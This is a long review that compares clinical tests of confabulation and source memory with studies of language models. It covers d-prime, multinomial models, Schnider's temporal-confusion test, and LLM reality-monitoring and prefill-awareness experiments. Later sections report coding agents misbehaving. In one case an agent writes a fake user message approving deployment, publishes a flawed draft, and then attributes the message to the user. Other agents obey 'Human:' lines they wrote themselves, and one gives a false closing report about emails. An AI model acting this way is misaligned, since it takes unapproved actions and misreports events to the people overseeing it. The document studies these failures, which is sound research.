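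Testers also have to choose the material. On a ward, ordinary events such as visiting hours or the end of the working day can prompt confabulation, but a model responds to whatever the tester supplies. Chen's near-zero result would have looked reassuring if the study had stopped there. Smyth and colleagues chose demanding jobs, developed mainly by testing Claude Opus, because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. Their rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews and not to everything people ask agents to do.

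Sampling real use avoids this problem. OpenAI already monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use in its products for misaligned behaviour, and a similar system could count actions the model claims to have taken but did not. Ordinary conversation is harder to rate because a transcript shows whether an agent opened a file, but not whether a claim about the outside world is true.

Monitoring on that scale requires models as raters, and their reliability depends on the question. For example, Chen also rated, from 0 to 6, how far each reply presented the model as the user's only source of support. Human raters agreed well about extreme replies (.82, where 1 is perfect) but no better than chance about those in the middle. On the middle replies, two model raters differed by about one point on average, and showing them the whole conversation did not help. Model raters should do better on a much narrower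 question, such as whether an agent opened a file. Testers should still compare a sample of the ratings with human judgements, because two models can agree by making the same mistake.

The distinction between provoked and spontaneous confabulation also needs adapting. An agent normally writes a closing report because its task calls for one, so almost any false claim in it would count as provoked under the clinical definition. A rater can instead record whether anyone asked for the particular detail that was false. In the Gmail case, the user needed to know what had happened to the threads, so the false report answered an implied question. An invented breakup in a conversation about someone else's life is closer to the stories that patients tell nurses unprompted.

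## How source-monitoring tests are built and scored

Source-monitoring tests measure how well people can work out from memory who said what, information that a transcript records for each message. The tester chooses every item and its source in advance, and so knows the right answer to every question, which a nurse rating a patient on a ward often does not.

### What the subject does

Sarafoglou, Kuhlmann and colleagues describe the usual format of a source-monitoring test in *Refining Bayesian hierarchical MPT modeling* (2024). In the study phase, people learn items from two or more sources, such as words spoken by a man and words spoken by a woman. In the test phase, they see the same items mixed with new ones. They decide whether each item is old or new and name the source of the ones they call old.

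In a test of reality monitoring, the subject is one of the sources. Garrison and colleagues gave 45 healthy adults well-known word pairs. Some pairs were complete, such as "Laurel and Hardy", while others stopped at "Laurel and", so people had to imagine the second word. In the test phase, people saw or heard "Laurel" and answered whether they had perceived the other word, had imagined it, or had not met the pair before. Each block had 24 pairs to study, followed by a test on those pairs and 12 new ones.

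The delay before testing varies. Garrison and colleagues tested people straight after each block, whereas the experimenter who taught little-known facts to a man with a head injury waited twenty minutes. Some testers ask two questions instead of one. Lancelotte and Morcom (2026), in *The contribution of semantic control to elaborative episodic encoding*, first asked whether a picture was old, then which of two tasks the person had done with it.

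The most common score for source memory is the share of recognised old items that the subject assigns to the right source. If someone recognises 50 old words and names the right speaker for 40, the score is 80%. This score is easy to calculate, but it doesn't separate correct answers that come from memory from those that come from guessing.

### New items, d-prime and response bias

A person who calls every item old will get all the old ones right. New items reveal this strategy, because the person will call them old too. They also show how a person answers without any memory to go on. A new word has no speaker, so someone who claims to recognise it and says the woman spoke it is showing a preference for that answer.

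Researchers often summarise old/new decisions with two numbers from signal detection theory. The hit rate *H* is the share of old items the subject calls old, and the false alarm rate *F* is the share of new items the subject calls old. *Effect of levels-of-processing on rates of forgetting* gives the standard formulas:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. D-prime measures how well the subject tells old items from new ones, and *c* measures response bias. It is 0 for someone with no preference, positive for someone who leans towards "new" and negative for someone who leans towards "old".

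For example, a subject with 88% hits and 8% false alarms has *z* values of about 1.17 and −1.41. That makes *d*′ about 2.58 and *c* about 0.12, so the subject distinguishes old items from new ones well and leans slightly towards answering "new". If either rate is 0% or 100%, *z* is infinite, and the researcher has to adjust the rate before using the formulas.

### Separating source memory from guessing

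These two numbers describe only the decision between old and new. Researchers often use the two-high-threshold model of source monitoring, which Ute Bayen, Kevin Murnane and Edgar Erdfelder published in 1996, to separate memory from guessing in judgments about the source as well. It is a multinomial processing tree model, which treats each answer as the end of a path through several steps and gives each step a probability. *TreeBUGS* (Heck, Arnold and Arnold, 2017) sets out the steps for two sources, A and B.

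| Parameter | Probability that the subject... | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *D* | recognises an old item as old, or a new item as new | .80 |
| *d* | remembers the source of an item he recognises | .50 |
| *b* | guesses "old" for an item he does not recognise | .40 |
| *a* | guesses A for an item he recognises but whose source he has forgotten | .50 |
| *g* | guesses A for an item he only guessed was old | .50 |

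A subject can correctly answer "A" to an item from source A in three ways. He can recognise the item and remember its source, recognise it and guess the source, or guess both. The probabilities of the three paths add up:

P("A" | A) = *Dd* + *D*(1 − *d*)*a* + (1 − *D*)*bg*

With the values in the table, this is .40 + .20 + .04 = .64. The probability of calling the item old at all is *D* + (1 − *D*)*b* = .88. The usual score for source memory is therefore .64/.88, or 73%. But the subject remembers the source of only .40/.88, or 45%, of the items he calls old, and the rest of the score comes from lucky guesses.

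Now suppose this subject guesses A 80% of the time, so that *a* and *g* are both .80, while *D*, *d* and *b* stay the same.

| Guessing | Score for A items | Score for B items | Share of false alarms called A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| 80% towards A | 89% | 56% | 80% |

The subject's memory has not changed, but a researcher who looked only at the scores might conclude that he remembers source A far better than source B. His guessing bias shows in his responses to the new items. He calls 8% of them old in both cases, and when his guesses favour A, he assigns four fifths of those items to A.

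Schaper, Bayen and Hey (2022), in *Remedying the Metamemory Expectancy Illusion in Source Monitoring*, report a case in which correcting for guessing reverses the result. People studied 64 household objects, each paired with a kitchen or a bathroom. Half were paired with the expected room, such as a frying pan with the kitchen, and half with the other room. The test added 32 new objects. In one group of 72 people, the usual score was 87% for objects in the expected room and 79% for objects in the unexpected one, so memory for expected rooms looked better. But when these people wrongly recognised a new object, they assigned it to the expected room 70% of the time. The multinomial model, which allows for such guesses, put the probability of remembering the source at .48 for expected rooms and .83 for unexpected ones. The estimate for expected rooms is imprecise, with a plausible range of .08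 to .79, because correct answers there are so often guesses.

A less obvious guessing bias can hide a difference in source memory. The usual scores for Lancelotte and Morcom's two tasks were similar, at about 64% and 61%, but the model's estimates of source memory were .42 and .22. When people guessed, they slightly favoured the second task, which raised its score and lowered the first task's score.

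### What the multinomial model assumes

The answers alone are not enough to estimate all of the model's parameters. The full model has eight, because recognition can differ between A items, B items and new items, and source memory can differ between A and B. The test yields nine proportions (three kinds of item with three possible answers each), but the three for each kind add up to 1, so only six are free to vary. Researchers therefore have to assume that some parameters are equal. The example above assumed that the subject detects new items as readily as old ones.

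Small samples also make it hard to test a single patient. At a false alarm rate of 8%, a test with 32 new items produces two or three false alarms per person, far too few to show which source the person prefers. Researchers used to pool everyone's answers, but Heck and colleagues warn that this can give misleading estimates if people differ. Newer methods give each person separate parameters but use the whole group's data to make the estimates more stable.

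The threshold is also an assumption. In the multinomial model, a person either recognises an item or has no information about it. Signal detection theory treats memory as a matter of degree, as *Bayesian modeling of item heterogeneity in dichotomous recognition memory data* explains. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same answers. If the subject in the example guessed "old" more freely, with *b* at .80, his hits would rise to 96% and his false alarms to 16%. *D* would stay at .80, indicating no change in memory, but *d*′ would rise from 2.58 to about 2.75. Even specialists cannot always tell a change in memory from a change in bias. *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* describes how Starns and his colleagues gave experts data from seven experiments without saying what had varied between the conditions, and the experts reached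 highly inconsistent conclusions.

Scores also depend on the assumed order of the steps. Cooper, Greve and Henson (2017), in *Assumptions behind scoring source versus item memory*, compared the usual model, in which people recognise an item and may then remember its source, with one in which they either recollect item and source together or rely on a feeling of familiarity. The two models fit a basic test with two sources equally well, but they describe a patient differently. In the example, the subject recollects 40% of the items with their source and finds two thirds of the rest familiar. If brain damage halves recollection to 20% and leaves familiarity unchanged, *d* in the usual model falls from .50 to .27, but *D* also falls, from .80 to .73, so the patient appears to have two deficits instead of one.

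Cooper and colleagues applied both models and the usual score to young adults, older adults, people with mild memory problems and three patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories. Their conclusions about which groups had impaired source memory depended on the method, and they write that there is "no theory-neutral way of scoring data".

### The externalising bias in schizophrenia

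Source-monitoring tests became important in schizophrenia research because of Richard Bentall's proposal, summarised in *Cognitive Attachment Model of Voices*, that people hear voices when they attribute their own inner speech to someone else. If he is right, people who hallucinate should mistake imagined items for perceived ones more often than the reverse on reality monitoring tests, a pattern called an externalising bias.

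Healthy people have this bias too, so patients need to show more of it than healthy people do. Garrison and colleagues found it in their word-pair test whether people read or heard the pairs, and whether they spoke them aloud or only thought them. One explanation is that people expect to remember anything they produced themselves. If a word seems familiar but they do not remember producing it, they conclude that it came from outside. Psychologists call this the "it had to be you" effect. In the multinomial model, it changes the guessing parameters *a* and *g* rather than *d*.

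Garrison and colleagues measured the bias as a share of errors. For imagined words, they divided the number called perceived by the number called either perceived or new. This score can suggest a bias where none exists, because people recognise words better when they have generated them. Suppose that subjects recognise 90% of imagined words and 83% of perceived ones, close to the rates in this experiment. If they remember the source of half of those and otherwise guess evenly between the sources, with *b* at .40 as before, source confusions would make up about 80% of the errors on imagined words and 70% of the errors on perceived words. The bias is probably still real, since other studies have found that healthy people also tend to attribute falsely recognised new items to an outside source.

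The best evidence about patients comes from a meta-analysis by Brookwell and colleagues. Its main finding was that patients who hallucinate attribute items from their own minds to outside sources more often than healthy people or people who do not hallucinate (reported in Garrison, Moseley and colleagues, 2017, *Testing continuum models of psychosis*).

In *Is it inside my head?*, Fivel, Lavandier and colleagues (2026) did not find a stronger bias towards judging imagined words as heard in patients with schizophrenia than in healthy controls. The 23 patients and 24 controls saw 24 words on a screen and were told before each one either to listen to it through headphones or to imagine hearing it. They then judged those words and 12 new ones as heard, imagined or new. The patients gave fewer correct answers than the controls for imagined words, but not for heard or new ones.

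Fivel and colleagues suggest that their patients were too mildly ill to show the effect. Seven of the 23 had no hallucinations, and the group's average symptom score was 62.8, compared with 80.9 in an earlier study. The sample was also too small to compare patients with and without hallucinations.

The deficit they did find may also reflect weaker memory for the words rather than for their source. They counted correct answers out of 12, so a patient who forgot an imagined word and called it new lost a point, just like one who thought he had heard it. With only 12 new words per person, there would also have been too few false alarms to estimate each person's guessing.

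The same participants listened to voices that the researchers had processed to seem inside or outside the head. Patients made more mistakes than controls in both directions. They correctly located the most realistic "outside" voices on about 71% of trials, compared with 92% for controls. But people who confused the location of sounds were not noticeably worse at reality monitoring, so hearing a sound in the wrong place and misremembering its origin may be separate problems.

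Results from healthy people who are prone to hallucinations also conflict. In an early study, students who scored high on a hallucination questionnaire more often attributed their own words to the experimenter. Garrison, Moseley and colleagues selected 47 people with very high or very low scores from a pool of 677 and found no such difference. Among the words they recognised, both groups correctly identified about 85% as perceived or imagined and over 90% as coming from themselves or the experimenter. They also showed the same externalising bias. The link with hallucinations is therefore reasonably well supported for patients as a group, but an externalising bias is poor evidence that a particular person hallucinates, since nearly everyone tested has some.

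### Schnider's test of source in time

Some patients know that an event happened to them but place it at the wrong time, as C did when he said he had been an aircraft technician the previous year. Schnider and colleagues designed a test for this confusion. They did not want to ask patients directly when they had learned something, because people with amnesia do badly at such questions for many reasons.

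The test uses a continuous recognition task, which has no separate study phase. On each of 120 trials, the subject sees a line drawing for two seconds and says whether it has already appeared. Eight drawings appear six times and 72 appear once, so there are 40 repeats to detect and 80 first appearances on which the subject can wrongly say yes.

About an hour later, the subject does a second run with the same drawings. The tester tells him to forget the earlier run and to say yes only if a drawing has already appeared in this one. In the 1996 version, the eight drawings repeated in the first run appeared only once in the second, and eight that had appeared once were repeated instead. *Forms of confabulation* (Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues, 2012) describes a later version in which only the order changes. In both versions, the subject has already seen every drawing in the first run,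 so he cannot rely on familiarity and has to tell whether he has also seen it earlier in the second.

The score is called temporal context confusion, or TCC. With *FP* for wrong yes answers and the numbers 1 and 2 for the runs,

TCC = *FP*₂/*Hits*₂ − *FP*₁/*Hits*₁.

A patient with 40 hits and 4 false positives in the first run, then 36 hits and 18 false positives in the second, has a TCC of 18/36 − 4/40 = .40. The first run serves as a control, so a patient who says yes to everything, with 40 hits and 80 false positives in both runs, has a TCC of 0.

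### Spontaneous and provoked confabulators

All the amnesic patients in the 1996 study who took this test did far better than chance in the first run, so they could store the drawings. In the second run, all five spontaneous confabulators tested had a higher TCC than any other amnesic patient or any healthy control. Amnesic patients who did not confabulate spontaneously did no worse than the controls. Provoked confabulation, measured by false words in list recall, did not correlate significantly with TCC (−.20).

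A patient can have one kind of confabulation without the other, as two women show. One left a test session to watch her children playing on the terrace, although her children were all adults. She was the most severe spontaneous confabulator in the group, but she recalled no false words. The other woman recalled 37 false words, most of them from other tests, including some she had taken days earlier, but she never confabulated in conversation.

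Schnider and colleagues also tested the old idea that patients confabulate to hide a gap in memory. They asked 15 questions about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" Three of the five spontaneous confabulators who took this test answered at most one question, and the group did not differ significantly from the others.

Nahum and colleagues repeated the work with 29 amnesic patients, ten of whom acted on their confabulations. TCC averaged .52 in those ten and .18 in the others, on either side of the .3 cut-off suggested by earlier studies. The groups now overlapped, but a randomly chosen confabulator would have a higher TCC than a randomly chosen patient from the other group about 88% of the time. By 2012, Schnider's group counted patients as this kind of confabulator only if they were disoriented, and TCC was strongly related to disorientation across the whole sample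 (a correlation of −.80 with the orientation score). The test may therefore detect disorientation as much as confabulation.

A second task in the 2012 study suggests that the problem extends beyond time. Patients had to predict which of two faces would have a black disk on its nose. Every few trials the disk failed to appear, which meant it had moved to the other face. On the trial that followed, the confabulators stayed with the old face 74% of the time, compared with 24% for the other patients. Schnider's group now explains both results as a failure of "reality filtering", an early process that normally suppresses memories and expectations irrelevant to the present.

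### The rival explanation from strategic retrieval

Moscovitch and Gilboa instead attribute confabulation to poor checking during strategic retrieval. Their strongest evidence against a purely temporal account comes from a study in which Gilboa and colleagues asked patients to retell well-known fairy tales and Bible stories. Patients who acted on their confabulations got more details wrong. These stories have no date in a patient's life, so confusion between past and present cannot easily explain the errors.

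Nahum and colleagues found some contrary evidence. Their ten patients confabulated more than the others about their own lives and present situation, but not significantly more about general knowledge. However, both groups made only about one general knowledge error per patient, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference. When the researchers removed the questions about orientation, the difference on personal questions was no longer significant either.

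A tester cannot decide between the two accounts from TCC alone. A patient might say yes in the second run because the memory from an hour ago feels as if it belongs to the present, or because he accepts any familiar drawing without checking. He might also have become readier to say yes to any drawing, which the tester cannot tell apart from confusion between the runs because every drawing in the second run has appeared before. Adding some entirely new drawings to that run would narrow down the possibilities a little, since only a patient who had become readier to say yes would often claim to recognise them.

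### A version for language models

The language-model tests most similar to Schnider's task are probably those of proactive interference, in which older information interferes with recall of newer information. A tester might write a long prompt in which a patient's blood pressure changes fifty times and ask for the latest reading. A model that gives an earlier reading has chosen the right kind of information from the wrong time. But these tests have no equivalent of the first run in Schnider's task, which measures how well the subject does before there is an earlier run to confuse with the current one.

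A closer copy would put two runs of words into one context window, with unrelated text between them in place of the hour's wait and a heading to mark the start of the second. For each word, the model would have to say whether it had already appeared under the current heading. The tester could calculate TCC exactly as for a patient and add new words to both runs. Unlike a clinician, who cannot remove the first run from a patient's memory, the tester could also delete it from the context window and repeat the second run. If the false positives disappeared, the first run must have caused them.

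A high TCC would still mean something different in a language model than in Schnider's patients, who had stored the drawings but could not tell which run they came from. The model would have both runs and the heading in its context window, so its errors would show a failure to use available information about order rather than a loss of memory for time. That would be useful to know about an agent that has to distinguish the results of today's software tests from those of an earlier attempt.

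A chatbot that stores notes between conversations would be a better match, because the first run could be in one conversation and the second in another. The tester would then need to check the notes. If the software had saved the words without dates, the model could not tell the runs apart, and a high TCC would reflect how the notes were stored.

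## Source-monitoring tests given to language models

A chatbot that cannot tell its own words from the user's may treat its own mistakes as facts that the user supplied. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested for this problem with word pairs, much as Garrison and colleagues tested people. They used six open-weight models, including four versions of Google's Gemma 3 (two with 12 billion weights and two with 27 billion) as well as Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4.

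### Word pairs completed by the user or the model

For half of the pairs, the model received both words and copied the second. For the other half, it received only the first word and generated a second that it had not used before. It also rated how closely the two words were related. It then labeled the second word "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own) and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

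Ranjan and colleagues laid out the conversation in three ways:

| Layout | What the model does | What comes between the word and the question about its source |
|---|---|---|
| Single turn | Gives all its answers in one reply | Nothing |
| Trial chain | Answers one question per message, then moves on to the next pair | One exchange |
| Episodic chain | Works through 10 or 20 pairs, then takes a separate test on all of them | The rest of the pairs and the earlier test questions |

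In the episodic chain, the test showed only the first word of each pair. Half of the runs included feedback after every answer. The lists also came in two lengths, which made four conditions, and each model completed each condition 200 times.

### Accuracy before and after a delay

In the single turn and the trial chain, all six models correctly identified 100% of their own words. This was easy because the word was just above the question, and a model that always answered "internal" would also have scored 100%. In the trial chain, Gemma 3 12B wrongly labelled about half of the supplied words "internal". Llama 3.3 correctly identified 94% of supplied words in the single turn and all of them in the trial chain.

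After the delay, average accuracy was 66% for supplied words and 48% for the models' own. Ranjan and colleagues see this as what the source monitoring framework predicts, since memories of outside events have more perceptual detail. But a preference for answering "external" would explain the figures more simply:

| Episodic chain | Supplied words right | Own words right | All answers right | Answers of "external" |
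|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% | 68.9% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% | 49.9% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the first two because each test had equal numbers of supplied and self-generated words. On average, feedback removed the preference for answering "external" and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. This bias was extreme in one version of Gemma 3 27B, which, without feedback, called all of its own words external in 376 of 400 runs.

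Without feedback, most models had a d-prime of about 0, so they could not tell the two sources apart. Llama 3.3 was the exception, scoring 2.01 for the shorter list and 1.62 for the longer one.

### Effects of feedback on Llama and Gemma

Llama 3.3's d-prime rose to 2.28 with feedback on the shorter list. That test had only five words from each source, so a perfect run gives a d-prime of about 2.77 after the correction for rates of 0% and 100%, and a run with one mistake gives about 2.06. Feedback seems mainly to have made bad runs rarer. The standard deviation across runs, calculated from the published standard errors, fell from about 1.6 to 0.6.

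Llama's type 2 area fell to .34 in the same condition, well below the chance level of .50. Ranjan and colleagues conclude that the model became more accurate while its confidence predicted its accuracy less well. But they report that its confidence predicted accuracy better among the supplied words alone. They attribute the low area to a difference in confidence between the two sources.

For example, suppose a model gets all five of its own words right with a confidence of 3. It gets four supplied words right with a confidence of 6 and one wrong with a confidence of 5. Among the supplied words, confidence separates right from wrong perfectly. But over all ten answers, the wrong one has higher confidence than five of the nine right ones, so the type 2 area is only 4/9, or .44. The published average also leaves out runs without mistakes, because they have no type 2 area. For a model as accurate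 as Llama, many of the remaining runs probably contained only one or two wrong answers.

With feedback, Gemma 3 12B's d-prime on the shorter list fell to −0.95, so it tended to call its own words external and supplied words internal. This may be partly because each feedback message named the correct source of the previous word. A model that repeated that source as its next answer would do slightly worse than chance, because fewer words from that source would remain in the test. But this strategy would give a d-prime of only about −0.2, so most of the reversal remains unexplained.

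### Copying errors

Some errors occurred before the models judged a word's source. When a model had both words and only needed to copy the second, it sometimes wrote a different one, which Ranjan and colleagues call a "reading hallucination". Gemma 3 12B did this with 63% of supplied words in the single turn.

A copying error makes the next question hard to score. If a model receives "needle" and "thread", writes "sewing" and then says that the word was its own, the answer key marks it wrong, even though the model did come up with "sewing". For words that the models had copied correctly, Ranjan and colleagues estimate that most models were at least 95% accurate in the first two layouts.

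Copying and judging the source can also fail separately. In the trial chain, Gemma 3 12B miscopied only 10% of supplied words, but its accuracy in identifying the source of the correctly copied ones fell from 100% to 54%. After a delay, correct copying helped much less. Without feedback, the models identified the source of 79% of the supplied words they had copied correctly and 68% of those they had not. Feedback multiplied the odds of a copying error by 3.7.

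A tester should first score whether the model copied each word correctly, then report source accuracy separately for the correctly copied words. Psychologists seldom need this check with people, because they can usually assume that a person has read the word on the screen.

### Missing new items and other limits of the design

The episodic test had no new items. Every first word came from the earlier pairs, and the model had to choose between "external" and "internal". Garrison and colleagues also offered a third answer, for new pairs. Without that option, a model that cannot find the pair has to guess, so the test cannot distinguish failing to remember a pair from remembering it but mistaking its source.

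A model could well have lost the whole pair, because the program that ran the models limits how much text they can read, and Ranjan and colleagues left that limit at its default. If a conversation exceeded the limit, some of the early pairs may no longer have been in the context window. Adding new first words to the test and allowing a third answer would help detect this. The tester could also ask the model for the second word.

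Unclear instructions may also have caused some errors. They described the test word as the first word of a pair for which the model "reported the same word as word_2 or imagined it", and a person might have asked what this meant.

The comparison with people is only qualitative, because the earlier human study from which Ranjan and colleagues took the word pairs had a different design and number of trials. In reality monitoring tests, people often imagine a word silently, whereas these models wrote theirs down, so people who say a word aloud would be a closer match.

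The models are also small, and none is from the 2026 frontier, so the near-chance results may not apply to the systems most people now use. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that performance depends on how many weights a model uses for each token, not how many it has in total. Their evidence is that Llama 4, the largest model, uses only some of its weights for each token and did no better than several smaller models, but one such model is not enough to establish this.

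### Written labels of who spoke

A more basic problem is that a model may be able to look up where a word came from, while a person has to remember it. Chat software turns a conversation into one long text that marks whether the system, the user or the assistant wrote each message. If the whole conversation fits in the context window, the original pairs are still there during the test. The model only has to find the pair and check whether the user's message contains a second word or a blank.

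A patient holding a transcript could pass the same test without remembering anything. If he failed, the clinician would suspect poor reading or attention before poor source memory. The models' low scores after a delay likewise suggest that they used a written record poorly, not that they forgot it.

Developers often remove a model's written reasoning from the conversation when the user sends the next message, as a contributor points out in the forum thread *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*. A tester could ask a model to choose a word in its reasoning without mentioning it in the reply, then ask about the word a turn later. This would be closer to asking people about a word they had silently imagined. But a failure would reflect the deletion of the reasoning, so the tester would need to repeat the test with the reasoning left in place.

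Users can mistake such a deletion for a fault in the model. When some complained that Anthropic's coding agent was forgetful and repetitive, the company traced the problem to a bug that kept removing the model's earlier reasoning. The model continued with less and less record of the reasons for its earlier actions.

### Style and other cues

A tester can place someone else's text in the assistant's part of the conversation to find out what models use, besides the label, to recognise their own work. The label then reads "assistant" whoever wrote the text, so the model can't use it to tell the two apart.

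Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models harmless questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters. They inserted text into the model's answers or reasoning, then asked whether the model had written everything itself. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of insertions that contradicted its usual preference, depending on where the text was inserted. It never denied writing an answer that was entirely its own.

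Those untouched answers serve the same purpose as new items, because they show how often the model says "not me" about text it did write. With no false alarms, the low detection rates may partly reflect caution about disowning text. Under the most favourable prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning. Warning models about insertions in advance also made them disown more of their own text, so some of the improvement from prompting can come from a change in response bias.

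Style was an important cue. When Wang and colleagues had another model rephrase the inserted reasoning, Claude models became much more likely to deny that it was theirs. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, models judge a text's source partly by how it sounds, even when its label indicates a different source.

Other cues had little to do with authorship. Some models were more likely to claim a coding transcript as their own if the task had succeeded. Opus 4.5 also cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software added to another model's messages, and removing the tags changed how often it claimed those messages. A high score on one kind of transcript may therefore not carry over to another. Opus 4.5 recognised its own work best in coding transcripts and was near chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern.

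Models can also respond differently to their own text without being asked about it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models each read their own answers and those of the other four. They measured the entropy of each model's predictions, which is low when the model is confident about the next token. Every model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, which they studied most closely, placing a text in the assistant's turn lowered entropy further, so the turn label and the text had separate effects. The version of this model without chat training showed almost no difference between its own text and others'.

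This implicit recognition resembles familiarity more than memory for a source. A model's own text is made of words to which it assigns high probability, and G. and Lindsey found evidence that unsurprising words lower the entropy of what follows. This can happen even if the model does not represent the text as its own.

### Words placed in a model's mouth

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether a model uses its earlier internal state when asked about its own output. Lindsey gave the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He replaced the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread", then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

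Lindsey then repeated the test, but added a pattern representing bread to the model's hidden states while it read the sentence. Lindsey found this pattern by recording the hidden states when the model was asked to talk about bread and subtracting the average for other words. The change made Claude Opus 4.1 more likely to accept "bread" as its intended answer. The model also invented reasons for having thought of bread, much as HW did to explain his first answer.

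The experiment used 50 combinations of sentence and word. Lindsey also added the pattern for an unrelated word to test whether any disturbance would produce the effect, and found that the pattern had to match the inserted word. Adding the matching pattern only after the word had appeared did not have the same effect, so the model was not just more willing to accept any mention of bread. The model could still copy the sentence accurately, which suggests that the change had not overwritten what it read.

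The assistant label was the same throughout, so the model could not have used it to find the answer. The test's logic is similar to the source monitoring framework, in which people recognise a thought as their own partly from traces of the mental work that produced it. Lindsey notes that the model might compare the word with a stored intention, or might work out again what it would have said. The altered states could affect either process. The effect was strongest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 and weaker in other Claude models, and Lindsey describes such abilities as highly unreliable.

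G. and Lindsey tried to locate the stored intention in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it to "think of a food" and describe it, but started its answer with "Haggis is". The model could often report that someone else had written the opening. The researchers then replaced its internal record of the question with the record of a request to describe haggis. Across five topics, the probability that the model would report an inserted opening was between .56 and .99 before the replacement. Afterward, it was below .01 for four topics and .16 for the other.

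They conclude that the model compares its answer with an intention stored alongside the question. But the new record also contained a different question, to which "Haggis is" would be a natural reply, so the model may have only checked whether the answer fitted the question. Lindsey's experiment is better evidence that a model uses an internal state, because the sentence stayed the same.

### Who-said-what errors in coding agents

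In January 2026, the programmer Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find the five worst errors in a draft article. It found them, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the draft with the errors in it. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied that Dwyer had written the message. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) also describes a flight search in which the agent asked whether it should continue, then answered its own question as if it were the user.

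In *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, other users also report that the agent, left to monitor long training runs, wrote messages beginning with "Human:" and followed the instructions in them. One user interrupted the agent after such a message and said he hadn't typed it. The agent agreed and disregarded the message.

Dwyer first blamed the software around the model for labelling internal messages as the user's. He added in *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026) that readers had questioned this explanation, because people had seen the same fault with other programs and models. The fault seemed to occur more often in conversations that had nearly filled the context window.

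Messages that a user never sent can come from both the software and the model. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a user of the code editor Cursor complains about such messages, and the company's staff identify two bugs. Cursor sometimes added a message asking the model to continue after it had already finished. Separately, the model wrote tags such as "Human:" in its own output, and the software failed to treat them as ordinary text.

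Some faults come from the software around the model rather than the model itself. Anthropic fixed a bug in which Claude Code treated messages from scheduled tasks as if the user had typed them, which meant those messages could approve an action awaiting the user's permission. Anthropic also fixed a bug in which the software attributed the user's messages to the main agent when the user was viewing a secondary agent.

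To diagnose a wrong answer about who wrote a message, a tester needs to know both its author and the label it had when the model read it:

| Author | Label | What a wrong answer indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Assistant | The model misjudged the source |
| Model | User | The software mislabelled the message, perhaps after the model wrote a user's tag |
| Software | User | The label did not distinguish the software from the person |
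| User | User | The model misjudged the source |

Dwyer's case belongs in either the first or the second row, but we can't tell which from his screenshots. To find out, the tester needs the exact text that the software sent to the model. The tester can then correct any wrong labels, replay the conversation and ask the model again who wrote the message. If the model still attributes its own words to the user, wrong labels aren't the cause.

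Even correct labels can be ambiguous. *F 002 claude user role is not human*, an analysis of Claude Code histories, found that 86.7% of entries labelled "user" had probably not come from a person. Many were tool results, which the software puts in the user's part of the conversation by design. According to LiteLLM's *bedrock invoke prompt caching incident*, Claude Opus 4.8 became the first model to accept separate "system" entries within a conversation in May 2026, which gives developers another label for messages from the software.

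These reports show that models in ordinary use confuse who said what, but not how often they do so. Users are most likely to notice an error when it has an unwelcome result, such as a published draft full of typos.

Agents can also adopt another agent's role. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had agents with different roles talk to each other in more than 2,500 conversations. In up to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting, an agent abandoned its role and began to mirror its partner. This appeared as conversations grew longer, and a more structured reply format reduced it to 9%. The researchers measured the agents' behaviour and not their judgements about source, so an agent that mirrors its partner may still be able to identify who said what.

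*XYEval* (2026) reports behavior closer to a source error. When users gave coding agents misleading advice, the agents' use of phrases such as "I think" more than doubled, and they often presented the user's suggestion as their own hypothesis. But a person who says "I think the cache is the problem" may have accepted a colleague's idea without forgetting whose it was. To find out whether an agent has made a source error, a tester would have to ask it where the idea came from.

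## Comparing self-rated ability with performance

A test for anosognosia compares what a patient says he can do with a measure of what he can do. When a patient denies that his arm is paralysed, the examiner can check by watching the arm. Memory and judgement are harder to observe in a short visit, so clinicians also use relatives' reports and test scores. The diagnosis can depend on which of these they treat as accurate.

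### How clinicians measure unawareness

| Test | What the patient does | What the tester compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Bisiach's scale | Answers increasingly direct questions about a paralysed limb | What the examiner can see |
| Clinical Insight Rating Scale | Talks about his difficulties in an interview | The clinician's judgement, after also interviewing a carer |
| Anosognosia Questionnaire–Dementia (AQ-D) | Answers 30 questions about everyday abilities, interests and mood | An informant's answers to the same questions |
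| VATA-m | Rates how hard he would find the everyday actions shown in pictures | A carer's or physiotherapist's ratings |
| Self-appraisal | Predicts or grades his own test score | The score |

Bisiach's scale measures how much prompting a patient needs before he acknowledges a paralysis. Pacella, Scandola and colleagues (2022) describe the scoring in *Temporal judgments of actions following unilateral brain damage*. A patient scores 0 if he mentions the paralysis when asked about his health in general; 1 if he mentions it only when asked about the strength of the limb; 2 if he admits it only after a demonstration, such as trying to raise the arm; and 3 if he never admits it. Pacella and colleagues add a score of 1.5 for patients who report some weakness but blame it on something else, such as an old operation.

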